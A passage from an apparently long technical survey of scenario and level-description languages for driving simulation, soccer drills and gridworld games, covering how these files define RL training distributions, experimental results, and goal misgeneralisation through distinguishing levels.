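Across four scenarios with hand-written constraints, repeated solving had a 23% higher success rate than a fixed plan. The difference was significant in only two of them. Rong and colleagues' explanation is that the triggers in the other two don't depend on how the ego behaves. In training, an ego that hangs back to avoid a cut-in may gain nothing if repeated solving keeps adjusting the other car's plan until it can cut in at the required distance, though hanging back might help on a real road.

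This method also avoids rejection sampling. To place five cars more than 20 metres apart on a 100-metre road, a solver can calculate a valid arrangement directly instead of making thousands of random draws. But it might return the same arrangement every time, such as cars at 0, 21, 42, 63 and 84 metres. Rong and colleagues didn't measure how statistically realistic their scenes were.

### One file, three distributions

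The cut-in file shows how much the choice of tool can matter. If we treat the cars as points, the other car gains between 10 and 35 metres on the ego in 4 to 10 seconds, so its average speed advantage is between 1 and 8.75 metres per second. The table shows how often this advantage exceeds 5 metres per second (18 km/h) under three ways of choosing the values, all of which satisfy the file.

| How the tool chooses | Share of fast cut-ins |
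|---|---|
| Draws both distances and the duration uniformly | 12% |
| Draws the speed advantage uniformly, then finds distances and a duration to match | 48% |
| Always uses the shortest duration and draws the distances uniformly | 67% |

An agent trained with the last of these tools would meet fast cut-ins more than five times as often as one trained with the first. Specifying "uniform sampling" wouldn't remove the difference, because two of the tools sample uniformly but over different quantities.

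### Where the standards do allow probabilities

The DSL can still use probabilities through external code. ASAM's *Annex C*, an informative appendix to the current version 2.2, shows how a file can call such code to draw a value from a normal or Poisson distribution and use it in a constraint. How these distributions are implemented is outside the scope of the standard. An author can therefore specify how often fast cut-ins should occur, but another company needs the same external code to reproduce those frequencies.

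XML has more built-in support for probabilities, although it is the more script-like format. In version 1.4, ASAM's *9.3 Parameter value distribution file* describes a separate file that can assign a parameter a uniform, normal, log-normal or Poisson distribution, a histogram or a list of weighted values. The file can also set the number of runs and the random seed. These random distributions apply to each parameter independently, so they cannot directly express a pattern such as faster drivers leaving longer gaps.

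GeoScenario2, an XML-based language built on OpenStreetMap, also mixes the two approaches, accepting both plain ranges such as `10:30` and named distributions. According to its *GeoScenario Architecture*, scenario authors must define the details of those distributions elsewhere. Gamage and Gamage argue that stand-alone languages such as Paracosm, a testing language built around parameterised test cases, often lack the standardised semantics that would let different tools share scenarios.

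### When the set is enough

Leaving out probabilities makes sense for testing a requirement. Suppose the ego vehicle must never collide in any permitted cut-in. A single collision shows that the vehicle fails the requirement, however rarely that cut-in happens on real roads. The engineer needs to know exactly which cut-ins the requirement covers, and a tool that looks for difficult ones is more useful than one that copies everyday traffic. ASAM designed the DSL for this kind of work.

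The argument is weaker when the ego passes. A hundred successful runs are poor evidence about the whole set if the solver produced a hundred near-copies of one plan. Failure rates also depend on how the tool chooses scenes. In *VAST*, Ito and Azumi (2026) used Scenic to test the same driving software in two sets of runs that both fit the description "a vehicle approaches a blind intersection from the side." When they placed the crossing vehicle anywhere along its approach and released it after a random delay, 10 of 25 runs produced a dangerous encounter by their timing thresholds. When they placed it near the intersection and released it as the ego arrived, 20 of 25 did.

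The frequency of each scenario matters for training because it is that scenario's weight in the objective J(π). Even for an agent that sees the whole level, the frequencies are irrelevant in principle only if they are all nonzero, and a solver that keeps returning similar plans may never produce most of the scenes the file allows. A DSL file without probabilities therefore doesn't define a training distribution until someone chooses a tool and its settings. To let others repeat the training, a researcher would have to publish the tool, its settings and any random seed along with the file, or else publish the concrete scenarios the tool generated.

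## What training and testing on scenario programs has shown

### The same number of images in a different mix

The first training experiments with Scenic used SqueezeDet, a neural network that draws a box around each car it detects in a road image. SqueezeDet learns from labelled images and takes no actions, so these experiments concern perception and not reinforcement learning. They are also old, since the first version of the study dates from 2018. But they isolate the effect of the distribution well, because Fremont and colleagues kept the number of training images fixed and changed only the mix.

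Fremont and colleagues started with 5,000 images from *Grand Theft Auto V*, which other researchers had collected by having a program take screenshots while the game's own drivers roamed the city. Detectors trained on these images drew less accurate boxes around cars when one car partly hid another. Fremont and colleagues wrote a short Scenic program that places one car behind another and slightly to the side. They generated 250 images from it and replaced a random 5% of the original set with them. The results are averages over eight training runs.

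| Training set | Precision, ordinary images | Recall, ordinary images | Precision, overlapping cars | Recall, overlapping cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.9% | 37.1% | 62.8% | 65.7% |
| 5% replaced | 73.1% | 37.0% | 68.9% | 67.3% |

Precision, the share of predicted boxes that match a real car, rose by 6.1 points on overlapping cars, with no loss on ordinary images. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because the reported spread for the original set was also 6.1 points.

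Another experiment started from a single mistake, in which the detector took one car for three. Fremont and colleagues wrote several variations of the scene and found that the car's closeness to the camera and the viewing angle contributed to the error. They then replaced 10% of the training set in three different ways and measured precision on a general test set, which was 82.9% before the change:

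- Varied images of cars close to the camera raised it to 87.4%.
- Images of close cars seen only at a shallow angle raised it to 84.0%.
- Cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the one failed image lowered it to 78.7%.

Fremont and colleagues suspect that the detector overfitted to the copies, and perhaps also to the narrow range of angles. The broadest description of the failure worked best, though recall fell by about one point.

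### Soccer drills on the other side of the field

Azad and colleagues applied Scenic to reinforcement learning. Their soccer benchmark has 32 scenarios, including 13 new drills (nine for defence and four for attack). They trained each agent for 5 million steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy through small updates, and repeated the training with 10 random seeds.

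A drill ends at the first goal, so the average goal difference lies between −1 and 1. A good attacker gets close to 1, while a good defender gets close to 0 by not conceding. The drills varied widely in difficulty. Agents reached about 0.5 in an easy crossing drill but learned almost nothing in one where three opponents guard two attackers.

Azad and colleagues then changed the starting positions but kept the formations and the other players' behaviour the same. In one test, they moved the pass-and-shoot drill from the left side of the field to the right. Agents that had scored about 0.6 in training failed on the mirrored drill. The rules and the reward are the same on both sides, but the agents see the field as a grid of player positions. In training, the attack had always started in the same part of the grid, so they could collect all the available reward without learning to play on the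 right.

Scores fell noticeably in most attacking drills and less in several defensive ones. Azad and colleagues conjecture that the defensive agents generalised better because their starting positions had varied more in training. This is plausible, but attack and defence also differ in other ways, and the tests were not all alike. Some mirrored a formation, while others widened the starting regions. Training agents on the same drill, some with narrow starting regions and some with wide ones, would test the conjecture more directly.

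Azad and colleagues also tested an agent that other researchers had trained on full 11-against-11 games and that beat an easy opponent by an average of 6.99 goals. In the new scenario, the agent had two unmarked teammates near the opposing goal, so a good pass would probably lead to a shot. The simulator's built-in players ran straight towards the ball, so Azad and colleagues wrote a Scenic behaviour that kept the teammates near the goal and onside.

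The agent averaged only 0.1 in this scenario, far below the maximum of 1. This score isn't directly comparable with 6.99, because a full game allows many goals and the scenario stops after one. After 5 million more training steps on a mirrored version of the scenario, the agent averaged 0.67 on the original.

In this case, training on one side of the field helped on the other, possibly because the agent had already played full games all over the field, whereas the pass-and-shoot agents had only attacked from the left. The experiment used one agent and had no comparison run with 5 million extra steps of ordinary play. Azad and colleagues also don't report whether the agent still won full games by seven goals after this training.

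A suitable distribution isn't always enough for an agent to learn a task. For five drills where PPO struggled, Azad and colleagues wrote simple Scenic policies for the learner's player and recorded 8,000 samples of play from each. Agents that first imitated these recordings and then trained with PPO did significantly better in three of the drills and about as well in the other two. The reward and starting positions were the same with and without the recordings.

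### Fine-tuning cars on dangerous scenes

Recorded traffic contains few dangerous moments, so researchers who want a car to practise avoiding collisions often generate the scenes instead. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded driving, the ego vehicle never moves in 20% of the recordings, and 30% begin with no other road user within 10 metres.

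In *ChatScene* (Zhang, Xu and Li, 2024), a language model describes a dangerous situation, such as a pedestrian who steps out from behind a bus stop and stops in front of the ego vehicle. The system then finds matching pieces of Scenic code in a library and assembles them into a program. The work covers eight basic traffic situations, including lane changes and unprotected left turns, with five descriptions of each and 10 routes for the ego.

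For each description and route, the system runs 50 simulations. After every 10, it narrows each parameter's range to within one standard deviation of the average of the values that led to collisions. It then keeps the two collisions with the worst overall driving scores. As with VerifAI's cross-entropy sampling, the resulting scenes are tailored to the car used in the search.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the same car on scenes from eight of the routes, separately for each traffic situation. They tested it on the other two routes, using scenes from ChatScene and four older generators. *ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed the same procedure with a generator that contains no scenario program and controls the other vehicle with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. It searches for scenes in which the ego vehicle crashes although the collision is physically avoidable.

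| Scenes used for fine-tuning | Collision rate in the ChatScene test | Collision rate in the ScenePilot test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9% | 85.4% |
| Best of the four older generators | 13.5% | Not tested |
| ChatScene | 4.3% | 13.4% |
| ScenePilot | Not tested | 7.2% |

The averages don't show how much results differed between situations. In Ruan and colleagues' test, cars fine-tuned on ChatScene's scenes crashed less often than those fine-tuned on ScenePilot's when an obstacle appeared on a straight road (5% against 20%). The cars fine-tuned on ScenePilot's scenes crashed much less often during lane changes (12.5% against 55%) and unprotected left turns (7.5% against 40%).

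Whether a collision counts as avoidable depends on assumptions about the cars. Ruan and colleagues assume that the ego can brake at no more than 3 m/s², but the hard braking Gamage and Gamage measured in the same simulator works out to about 8.7 m/s². With the higher limit, the ego could avoid some collisions that ScenePilot treats as unavoidable.

### What a fall in collisions proves

These results show that fine-tuning changed how the cars drove, including on new routes. They also show some transfer between generators, since only about a fifth of the scenes in the ChatScene test came from ChatScene. In the ScenePilot test, about half came from the new generator.

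It is much less clear that the cars became safer in general. Cars fine-tuned on ChatScene's scenes with the same procedure had a collision rate of 4.3% in one test and 13.4% in the other. For lane changes, the rates were 11% and 55%. A collision rate depends on both the car and the test scenes, so it doesn't measure the car's chance of crashing on a road.

The test scenes also favour the fine-tuned car, because both teams selected scenes in which the original car did badly. Many collisions depend on precise timing, so a car that arrives at the junction a second later may miss the other vehicle without having learned to avoid it. Some of the improvement could therefore come from almost any change in driving style. Fine-tuning another copy of the car on ordinary traffic would help measure this effect, but neither team did this.

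New weaknesses are also hard to detect with scenes chosen to expose old ones. Wu and colleagues built a generator that places other vehicles where a given driving policy is likely to get into trouble. They found that it mainly detects that policy's failures and does not transfer to other policies. A fine-tuned car is in effect a new policy, so a stricter test would rerun the whole search against it.

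Another problem is that a car can avoid most collisions by standing still. Zhang and colleagues found that their car learned to stop when they fine-tuned it for longer. They saved a copy of the driving model every 50 simulations and reported the one with the lowest collision rate among those that completed more than 30% of the route. They chose 30% because the dangerous event usually comes after that point, but a model that drives up to the danger and then stops permanently could still qualify. Ruan and colleagues used the same rule. Neither team describes using a separate set of scenes to choose the copy, so the reported collision rates are probably somewhat too low.

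In the ChatScene test, the overall driving score rose from 0.63 to 0.91. The score includes route completion, so the selected cars probably did more than stand still. But it also includes collisions, and the fine-tuning results don't list route completion separately.

The training distribution probably explains the stopping. The car receives only four inputs: the distance to its next waypoint, its speed, its turning rate and whether there is a vehicle in front. It can't see a car approaching from the side, so it often can't tell a dangerous scene from a safe one in advance. As with the hidden maze exit, the best policy for such an agent depends on how common each case is. Stopping at every junction would be absurd in ordinary traffic, where danger is rare, but stopping makes much more sense in the fine-tuning scenes, where danger is nearly certain.

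The learning algorithm also changes how heavily different events count in training. Zhang and colleagues store collisions separately and draw up to 20% of each training batch from them, even when collisions have become rare.

### Searching for failures in simulation and on a track

Fremont and colleagues also used Scenic and VerifAI to search for failures of a basic driving program in CARLA. The ego turns right at an intersection while another car runs a red light. The requirement is that the two cars always stay more than 5 metres apart. VerifAI scores each simulation by

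ρ = (smallest distance between the cars, in metres) − 5,

so a negative score means that the ego violated the requirement, and a score just above zero means that it came close.

The Scenic program varied the other car's speed, the moment when the ego's light turned green, and the intersection. In 2,000 simulations on each of two maps, the ego violated the requirement in about 21% and 17% of runs. These percentages depend on the ranges in the program, which were not estimates of how often people run red lights. The pattern of failures was more useful. The timing of the light mattered most, and the worst intersections had four-lane roads and a turning radius of about 6.5 metres. Looking more closely at these intersections, Fremont and colleagues found that both cars were often merging into the same lane at once.

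A failure in simulation may be an artefact of the simulator. To check, Fremont and colleagues replayed simulated failures of the driving platform Apollo with a real car on a test track (*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*). If a failure happens again on the track, the simulator cannot be its only cause. If it doesn't, the simulator may have modelled the brakes, sensors or timing inaccurately, or the replay may have differed slightly from the simulated run. To find dangers that the simulation missed, engineers also have to replay some of the runs that were safe in simulation.

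### Testing against ranked objectives

The 5-metre rule is a single requirement, but real driving involves many, and they can conflict. A car may have to leave its lane to avoid a fallen cyclist. The *ScenicRules* benchmark combines Scenic programs with 19 objectives, such as avoiding collisions, keeping to the correct side of the road, making progress and driving smoothly. The objectives are grouped, and users can reorder the groups to suit the situation. For an ambulance on duty, they might put progress above some of the rules of the road.

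The benchmark uses the ranking to compute an error value for each run. If m objectives rank below a given one, violating it adds 2ᵐ to the error value. In an example with four objectives, a collision adds 8 and passing too close on the right adds 1, so a run with both has an error value of 9. With a strict ranking, violating one objective always adds more than violating all the lower ones combined, because 2ᵐ is greater than 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵐ⁻¹.

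The researchers selected 200 common scenarios, as different from each other as possible, from the over one million combinations of manoeuvres and relative positions that a program generator can produce. Another 27 scenarios reconstruct near-accidents from collision reports filed with California's Department of Motor Vehicles. The researchers tested two drivers, a rule-based program and a policy trained with PPO, on 30 versions of each scenario. The table gives average error values, rescaled so that 0 means no violations and 1 means the driver violated every rule.

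| Scenarios | Rule-based driver | PPO driver |
|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | 0.127 | 0.134 |
| Common, with pedestrians | 0.124 | 0.161 |
| Near-accidents, vehicles only | 0.470 | 0.252 |
| Near-accidents, with pedestrians or cyclists | 0.265 | 0.105 |

The rule-based driver has the lower error in common scenarios and the PPO driver in near-accidents. Which one looks better overall depends on how much weight the tester gives each type of scenario, even with the same objectives in the same ranking. The comparison isn't exact, because the search adapts to each driver, so the two may have faced different versions of a scenario. Both drivers violated at least one objective in 77% to 99% of runs, depending on the driver and the type of scenario, but even a slightly too small gap to another car counts as a violation.

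The researchers also compared their ranking with human judgements about pairs of driving trajectories in 92 situations. The ranking agreed with the majority preference about 81% of the time. Individual people typically agree with the majority about 84% of the time, so a single ranking had little room to improve. Choosing a separate ranking for each situation raised agreement to 86%, but some increase was inevitable because the researchers chose each ranking to fit the human judgements.

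In one of these situations, several pedestrians walk up close to the car. Under the standard ranking, the car should swerve or change lanes to keep its distance. Most people wanted it to stay on course, because the pedestrians had caused the problem and a sudden manoeuvre would be hard for others to predict.

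## Level-description languages for gridworlds and games

Driving and soccer programs leave the physics to a simulator, because a short scenario file can't model tyres, brakes and ball spin. In a gridworld, every object occupies a square and moves in whole steps, so a short file can describe the rules as well as the starting position. Languages for gridworlds and board games differ in how much of this they put in the file rather than in a game engine or separate code.

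### A game file and a level file

The Video Game Description Language (VGDL) puts a game's rules in one text file and the layout of each level in another. The following is a simplified game file for Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes into holes and cannot pull them.

```
SpriteSet
    wall   > Immovable
    hole   > Immovable
    box    > Passive
    avatar > MovingAvatar
InteractionSet
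    avatar wall  > stepBack
    box avatar   > bounceForward
    box wall box > undoAll
    box hole     > killSprite scoreChange=1
TerminationSet
    SpriteCounter stype=box limit=0 win=True
LevelMapping
    w > wall
    h > hole
    b > box
    A > avatar
```

The sprite set lists the types of object. The interaction set gives the effect of each kind of collision, so a box moves forward when the player walks into it and disappears when it reaches a hole. That last collision also adds 1 to the score, which serves as the reward. The termination set ends the game when no boxes are left. A level file is a grid of characters, which the level mapping translates into objects:

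```
wwwwwww
wA.b.hw
wwwwwww
```

A level's grid specifies a task only in combination with the rules in the game file. *General Video Game Rule Generation* (Khalifa, Green and colleagues, 2019) presents programs that generate rules to fit a given level. One of them makes the walls solid in half the games it generates and deadly to anything that touches them in the other half, so the same map can require quite different behaviour.

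VGDL is best known from the General Video Game AI (GVGAI) competition, in which agents play games their programmers haven't seen. The agents receive the state of the game but not the game file. *General Video Game AI* (Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues, 2018) reports 120 single-player and 60 two-player games in the competition's framework.

In the 2018 learning contest, entrants could train on two levels of each game, and the organisers tested them on three hidden levels. For comparison, the organisers also ran DQN, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In the first game, DQN scored 61.5 on a hidden level that closely resembled a training level, but −1 and 0.3 on the other two. A planning program that could simulate the results of its moves scored 41.7, 48.6 and 3.1 on the same levels.

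Griddly, a newer engine, uses a similar division but writes its files in YAML, a common format for configuration files that most programming languages can read and edit. A file has sections for the environment, the objects and the actions. The rule for a box that reaches a hole looks like this:

```
- Src:
    Object: box
    Commands:
      - remove: true
      - reward: 1
  Dst:
    Object: hole
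```

`Src` is the object that moves and `Dst` is whatever it moves into. The file can also define what the agent sees, such as a 7 by 7 window that turns with the agent. This choice affected the baseline results in *Griddly* (Bamford, Huang and Lucas, 2021). Agents that saw only nearby squares learned to solve some mazes by following the walls, but agents that saw the whole maze solved none.

Griddly is also much faster than GVGAI. With a randomly acting player in Sokoban, it rendered 5,012 frames per second, compared with 19 for GVGAI's Python interface. Agents still generalized poorly to new levels. Bamford and colleagues trained them on three levels of each of six games and tested them on two other levels of each, and the agents solved one of the 12 unseen levels.

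Hand-drawn level files like these define a list of levels. The training code usually sets how often each level comes up, which turns the list into a training distribution. Griddly files can also contain rules for generating levels. In *GriddlyJS*, Bamford, Jiang and colleagues (2022) used such rules to train an agent on randomised escape-room puzzles.

### Random levels in NetHack's des-files

NetHack is a dungeon game with more than 50 levels, which its developers describe in a language called the des-file format. *MiniHack the Planet* (Samvelyan, Kirk et al., 2021) introduced MiniHack, which turns des-files into reinforcement learning environments. A level designer can draw a fixed map in characters, as in VGDL, or let the engine generate part or all of it. `MAZEWALK` fills an area with a random maze, and `RANDOM_CORRIDORS` connects the rooms of a level. The word `random` can replace the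 type or position of almost anything.

The format also has loops, conditions and explicit probabilities. The engine runs a command prefixed with `[10%]:` one time in ten. The format also supports dice notation, so a designer can specify a roll of `2d6` (two six-sided dice) and add a monster if the total is below 7, which happens 42% of the time.

The percentage in a replacement command applies to the floor that remains when the command runs. In a hide-and-seek level, one command replaces 33% of the floor with clouds, and the next replaces 25% of the remaining floor with trees, so trees cover only about 17% of the room (0.67 × 0.25). Two later commands clear random paths between opposite corners, which removes some of the clouds and trees.

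A des-file does not specify rewards. By default, MiniHack gives +1 for reaching the staircase down and nothing for anything else. To change this, a researcher uses the Python `RewardManager` to list the events that earn rewards or end the episode. Samvelyan and colleagues give two versions of a labyrinth guarded by a minotaur. In one, the agent must eat an apple at the centre, and in the other it must reach a staircase on the same square. Reproducing a MiniHack task therefore requires both the des-file and the Python code.

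MiniHack's original release had 44 navigation tasks, 24 tasks that involve using objects, and 13 tasks adapted from other benchmarks. It ran about 10% faster than Procgen, but about ten times slower than Griddly on simple environments. The baseline agents found a key and unlocked a door in a room of 5 by 5 squares, but failed in a room of 15 by 15. They never earned any reward in the hardest river-crossing task, which has moving monsters and lava. These agents learned from scratch with the standard algorithms of 2021, so their failures don't show what current systems can do.

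### Two rivers of the same kind

Samvelyan and colleagues illustrate the des-file format with a short program that draws two rivers in a small room. This is the part that creates the rivers, with comments added:

```
# L is lava, W is water, I is ice
$river = TERRAIN: {'L','W','I'}
# put the three in random order
SHUFFLE: $river
# do the following twice
LOOP [2] {
    # draw a river of the first kind in the list
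    TERRAIN: randline (0,0),(10,10),5, $river[0]
    # add any monster anywhere
    MONSTER: random, random
}
```

`randline` draws a wandering line between two points, and `$river[0]` is the first item in the shuffled list. The list is shuffled once per level, before the loop, so both rivers in a level are made of the same material, which can be lava, water or ice.

If the `SHUFFLE` line were inside the loop, the engine would reorder the list before drawing each river, so the two choices would be independent. Three of the nine equally likely pairs would match, so the rivers would be the same kind one time in three.

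| | Shuffle before the loop | Shuffle inside the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Both rivers of the same kind | 100% | 33% |
| At least one lava river | 33% | 56% |
| Average number of lava rivers | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| One ice river and one lava river | 0% | 22% |

Each river is lava a third of the time in both versions, so the average number of lava rivers per level is the same. The versions differ in how one river's terrain relates to the other's.

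An agent can use this regularity. Lava kills the agent instantly, while ice is safe to walk on. Suppose the agent has just crossed a river of ice in a dark room, where it sees only the squares next to it. With the published program, the other river must also be ice, so the agent can run ahead without checking. If the shuffle were inside the loop, the other river would be lava one time in three, and running ahead would often be fatal.

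Both versions give a reward of +1 for reaching the stairs. In the published version, an agent that stops checking after the first ice river earns at least as much as one that keeps checking, and slightly more if checking takes time and later rewards are discounted. A level with one river of ice and one of lava would distinguish these two behaviors, but the program never generates one.

It would take an experiment to show whether an agent would learn the shortcut. The program illustrates the syntax and is not one of MiniHack's benchmark tasks. It is also unclear from the program whether its author wanted the rivers to match, since a designer might reasonably want a volcanic level to contain only lava.

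Some random choices have to depend on each other. In another of Samvelyan and colleagues' examples, one list holds classes of monster and a second holds the name of a monster from each class. The file rolls a die once and uses the result to pick from both lists. With a separate roll for each list, it could pair the minotaur with the class of angelic beings, which contains no minotaur.

Sampling levels is a good way to find such regularities. If the two rivers were independent, the chance that they would match in ten levels in a row would be 1 in 59,049, so ten levels are enough to reveal the pattern if somebody thinks to compare the rivers.

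Other regularities are easier for a reviewer to find and question because the author states them as rules. In *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Liu and David (2026) generate variants of a burning forest that a fire engine must drive through. In their 4 by 4 example, constraints in the file keep the start, the goal and a water source on the same three squares in every variant. The agent earns +1 the first time it reaches the water, so it can learn to visit that square without learning to recognise water.

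Liu and David also require every variant to be solvable. The river program doesn't check this, so a river of lava between opposite corners can separate the agent from the stairs.

### Sampling the rules as well as the layout

The languages so far usually keep a game's rules fixed while its levels vary. XLand, a 3D environment in which DeepMind trained agents to adapt to new tasks at roughly human speed, also varies the rules. It isn't publicly available, so Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *XLand-MiniGrid*, built an open gridworld on the same principle. Each task has a ruleset, which consists of a goal, some production rules and the objects present at the start. One of their examples, written out in words, is:

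```
goal: red ball next to green ball
rule: blue pyramid next to purple square -> red ball
rule: purple square next to yellow ball  -> useless object
```

The agent has to put a red ball next to the green ball, but there is no red ball at the start. It first has to carry the blue pyramid to the purple square, which turns the pair into a red ball. If it puts the purple square next to the yellow ball before doing this, it loses the square and can no longer reach the goal.

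A program generates rulesets by working backwards from the goal:

1. It picks a goal at random, such as holding an object or putting two objects side by side.
2. For each object in the goal, it picks a production rule that creates that object. It then does the same for the inputs of that rule, down to a set depth, and sometimes ends a branch early.
3. It adds distractor rules, which use up needed objects and never produce useful ones, and some objects that no rule uses.

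At the start of each episode, the environment places the initial objects at random. In the hardest benchmark, the chain is three rules deep. A goal with two objects can then require 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 rules, and up to four distractors can bring the total to 18.

Nikulin and colleagues used this program to create four benchmarks of a million rulesets each, plus versions of the two hardest with three million. Training draws tasks from these saved lists. The generation script contains the settings that determined which tasks are common, such as the hardest benchmark's 10% chance of ending a branch early.

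In the main experiments, the agent doesn't see the rules, so it has to discover them by trial and error and remember them over repeated attempts at the same task. After a trillion training steps on the hardest benchmark, which took three days on eight GPUs, the agent still performed well below the optimum. In another test, agents trained on only three types of goal did much worse on other types, even in the simplest benchmark. Nikulin and colleagues used a simple baseline algorithm and present these results as a starting point for other researchers.

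### Compiling game languages for GPUs

XLand-MiniGrid is fast because it runs thousands of copies of the environment at once on a GPU, a chip designed to perform the same calculation on many pieces of data. It is written in JAX, a Python library that compiles numerical code for such chips. Two projects from 2025 do the same for whole game languages, so a designer can write a new game without writing GPU code.

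PuzzleJAX runs games written in PuzzleScript, a language for grid puzzles that the game designer Stephen Lavelle published in 2013. Its mechanics are rewrite rules, which replace one local pattern with another. Sokoban needs just one:

```
[ > Player | Crate ] -> [ > Player | > Crate ]
```

The vertical bar separates neighbouring squares, and `>` marks an object's attempted move towards the next square. If the player is moving towards a crate, the rule makes the crate move in the same direction. The engine creates rotated copies of the rule for the other directions. It applies the rules in order and repeats each one until it changes nothing more, so simple rules can produce gravity or spreading fire.

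Earle, Todd and colleagues (2025) offer more than 2,500 existing games as training environments in *PuzzleJAX*. They check their versions by searching for solutions in the original engine and replaying the moves in the new one, which runs the games 2 to 16 times as fast.

A PuzzleScript game defines a win condition but no score. To train agents, Earle and colleagues derived a reward from each game's win condition, based on how much closer each move brought the player to meeting it. This reward badly misled agents in *Atlas Shrank*, where the player lifts boulders to build stairs up to a door. The player wins by standing on the door, so the reward led agents to stand directly below it, sometimes several floors down. Making progress from there required walking away from the door, which lowered the reward.

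In tests on a small selection of games, a simple exhaustive search solved every level in half of them and generally did better than reinforcement learning or language models. Earle and colleagues say the language-model results need updating with newer models. The language models tested also had no memory of their earlier moves, which would have disadvantaged them in long puzzles.

Ludax is a language for two-player board games without hidden information. The main rules of Yavalath, a game played on a board of hexagons, fit in a few lines:

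```
(play (repeat (P1 P2)
    (place "token" (destination (empty)))))
(end
    (if (line "token" 4) (mover win))
    (if (line "token" 3) (mover lose)))
```

Players take turns placing a token on any empty cell. Making a line of four wins, and making a line of three loses. The order of the end conditions matters, as it did for the rivers, because Ludax checks them from top to bottom and any line of four contains a line of three. If the losing condition came first, a player who made four in a row would lose. According to Khalifa and colleagues, a computer search through rules in an earlier game language produced Yavalath, which is now sold commercially.

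To compile a game, Ludax turns each small component, such as the test for a line of four, into a JAX function and combines these functions into larger ones. It computes every possible line on the board in advance, so the running game only looks them up. In *Ludax*, Todd, Padula and colleagues (2025) measured speeds from about 3 to 450 times those of Ludii, an established language with more than 1,400 games. Training agents to play Reversi took about three hours on one GPU. Training with a hand-written GPU version of the game was about 1.5% faster and produced equally strong players.

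The choice of language also affects the set of actions a learning agent chooses from, even when the games are equivalent. In Ludii's version of Connect Four, a player chooses one of seven columns and the piece drops. In Ludax's version, a player chooses one of the board's 42 cells, and the rules forbid choosing a cell if the one below it is empty.

A Ludax file specifies the opponent's legal moves but not its strategy. The Reversi agents learned by playing against themselves, so the positions they practised on changed as they improved. The game always starts from the same position and has no element of chance, so all the variety in those positions came from the players' choice of moves.

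### What each language makes explicit

The table compares the typical use of these languages and the two main driving languages. Most of the languages have ways to add features that the table leaves out.

| Language | Starting states | Dynamics | Other agents | Reward | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGDL | Hand-drawn grids | Collision rules | Built-in types, such as chasers | Score changes in the collision rules | In some behaviour; none over levels |
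| Griddly | Hand-drawn grids or generation rules | Action rules | Action rules or other players | In the action rules | Optional |
| des-file (MiniHack) | Maps, mazes and random placement | NetHack's engine | Placed by the file, controlled by NetHack | Separate Python code | Percentages, dice and shuffles |
| XLand-MiniGrid | Listed objects in random positions | Production rules and fixed movement | None | Follows from the goal | In the generation script |
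| PuzzleScript (PuzzleJAX) | Hand-drawn grids | Rewrite rules | Rewrite rules | Win condition only | In some rules; none over levels |
| Ludax | One fixed setup | Rules of play | Legal moves only | Win, loss or draw | None |
| Scenic | Distributions and constraints | Simulator | Scripted behaviours, often with random choices | Outside the program | Throughout the program |
| OpenSCENARIO DSL | Conditions and ranges | Simulator | Conditions on their movements | None | Only through external code |

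Scenic and des-files specify most explicitly how often each kind of level occurs, but neither normally contains the reward. To learn what an agent was trained to do, a reviewer would have to read both the scenario program and the reward code.

### A rich engine or a small language

MiniHack's main advantage is that its tasks can use everything already in NetHack, including more than 580 types of monster and 450 items. In one task, the agent has to cross a river of lava. It may find a potion, a ring or a pair of boots that lets it float across, or a wand or horn that freezes the lava. The des-file only has to place one of these objects in the room. In Griddly or VGDL, the author would first have to write the rules for floating and freezing.

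However, a reader can't learn those rules from the file. A line can place a wand of cold without specifying that the wand freezes lava. With `MONSTER: random, random`, NetHack chooses the monster, so the file doesn't show how often a dangerous one appears. It also doesn't show that doors sometimes fail to open at the first attempt. The player's default character is a rogue in most navigation tasks and a caveman in tasks that involve objects. Samvelyan and colleagues recommend using the same character when comparing methods, because the character can affect the difficulty.

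A fixed engine also limits what authors can change. When Samvelyan and colleagues adapted tasks from MiniGrid, a simpler gridworld, they couldn't reproduce its coloured keys and doors, because NetHack's have no colours. XLand-MiniGrid has a similar limit on a smaller scale. Researchers can freely combine its 14 types of goal and 11 types of production rule, but adding a new type means editing the source code.

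A PuzzleScript file contains almost everything specific to its game, so a researcher can change a single rule to test whether an agent depends on it. This works best for short files. Sokoban's one rule is easy to understand, but *Atlas Shrank* has 44, and the engine may apply several of them repeatedly after a single move, so a reader who has checked each rule may still fail to predict their combined effect.

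Researchers studying whether an agent can handle many unfamiliar objects can save years of work by using NetHack. For those studying which feature of the training levels an agent relied on, a small language makes it easier to build two sets of levels that differ only in that feature. The river program has some of both advantages, because moving its `SHUFFLE` line decouples the kinds of the two rivers but leaves NetHack's rules for lava and ice unchanged.

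## How the training distribution completes the reward function

Moving the `SHUFFLE` line in the river program adds levels on which a careless agent can die, so the same reward favours a more careful agent.

### Levels that separate two goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues define such levels formally. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. It is distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible true return by more than some margin C. In the mouse mazes, where the true goal is the cheese and the proxy goal is the top-left corner, the definitions sort levels as follows:

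| Level | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Non-distinguishing | The shortest path to one is the shortest path to the other |
| Cheese elsewhere, both within reach | Distinguishing | The mouse can go to the corner and stay there |
| Cheese elsewhere, corner walled off | Distinguishing | Every policy is optimal for the proxy goal, including those that ignore the cheese |
| Cheese elsewhere, cheese walled off | Non-distinguishing | Every policy earns zero under the true goal, so none is worse than another |

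In the last row, the reward is zero whether the mouse runs to the corner or looks for cheese, so it never counts against pursuing the proxy goal. The definitions depend only on that, even though a person watching could easily tell the two behaviors apart. The third row is a weaker case than the second because a mouse that cannot reach the corner may still wander onto the cheese.

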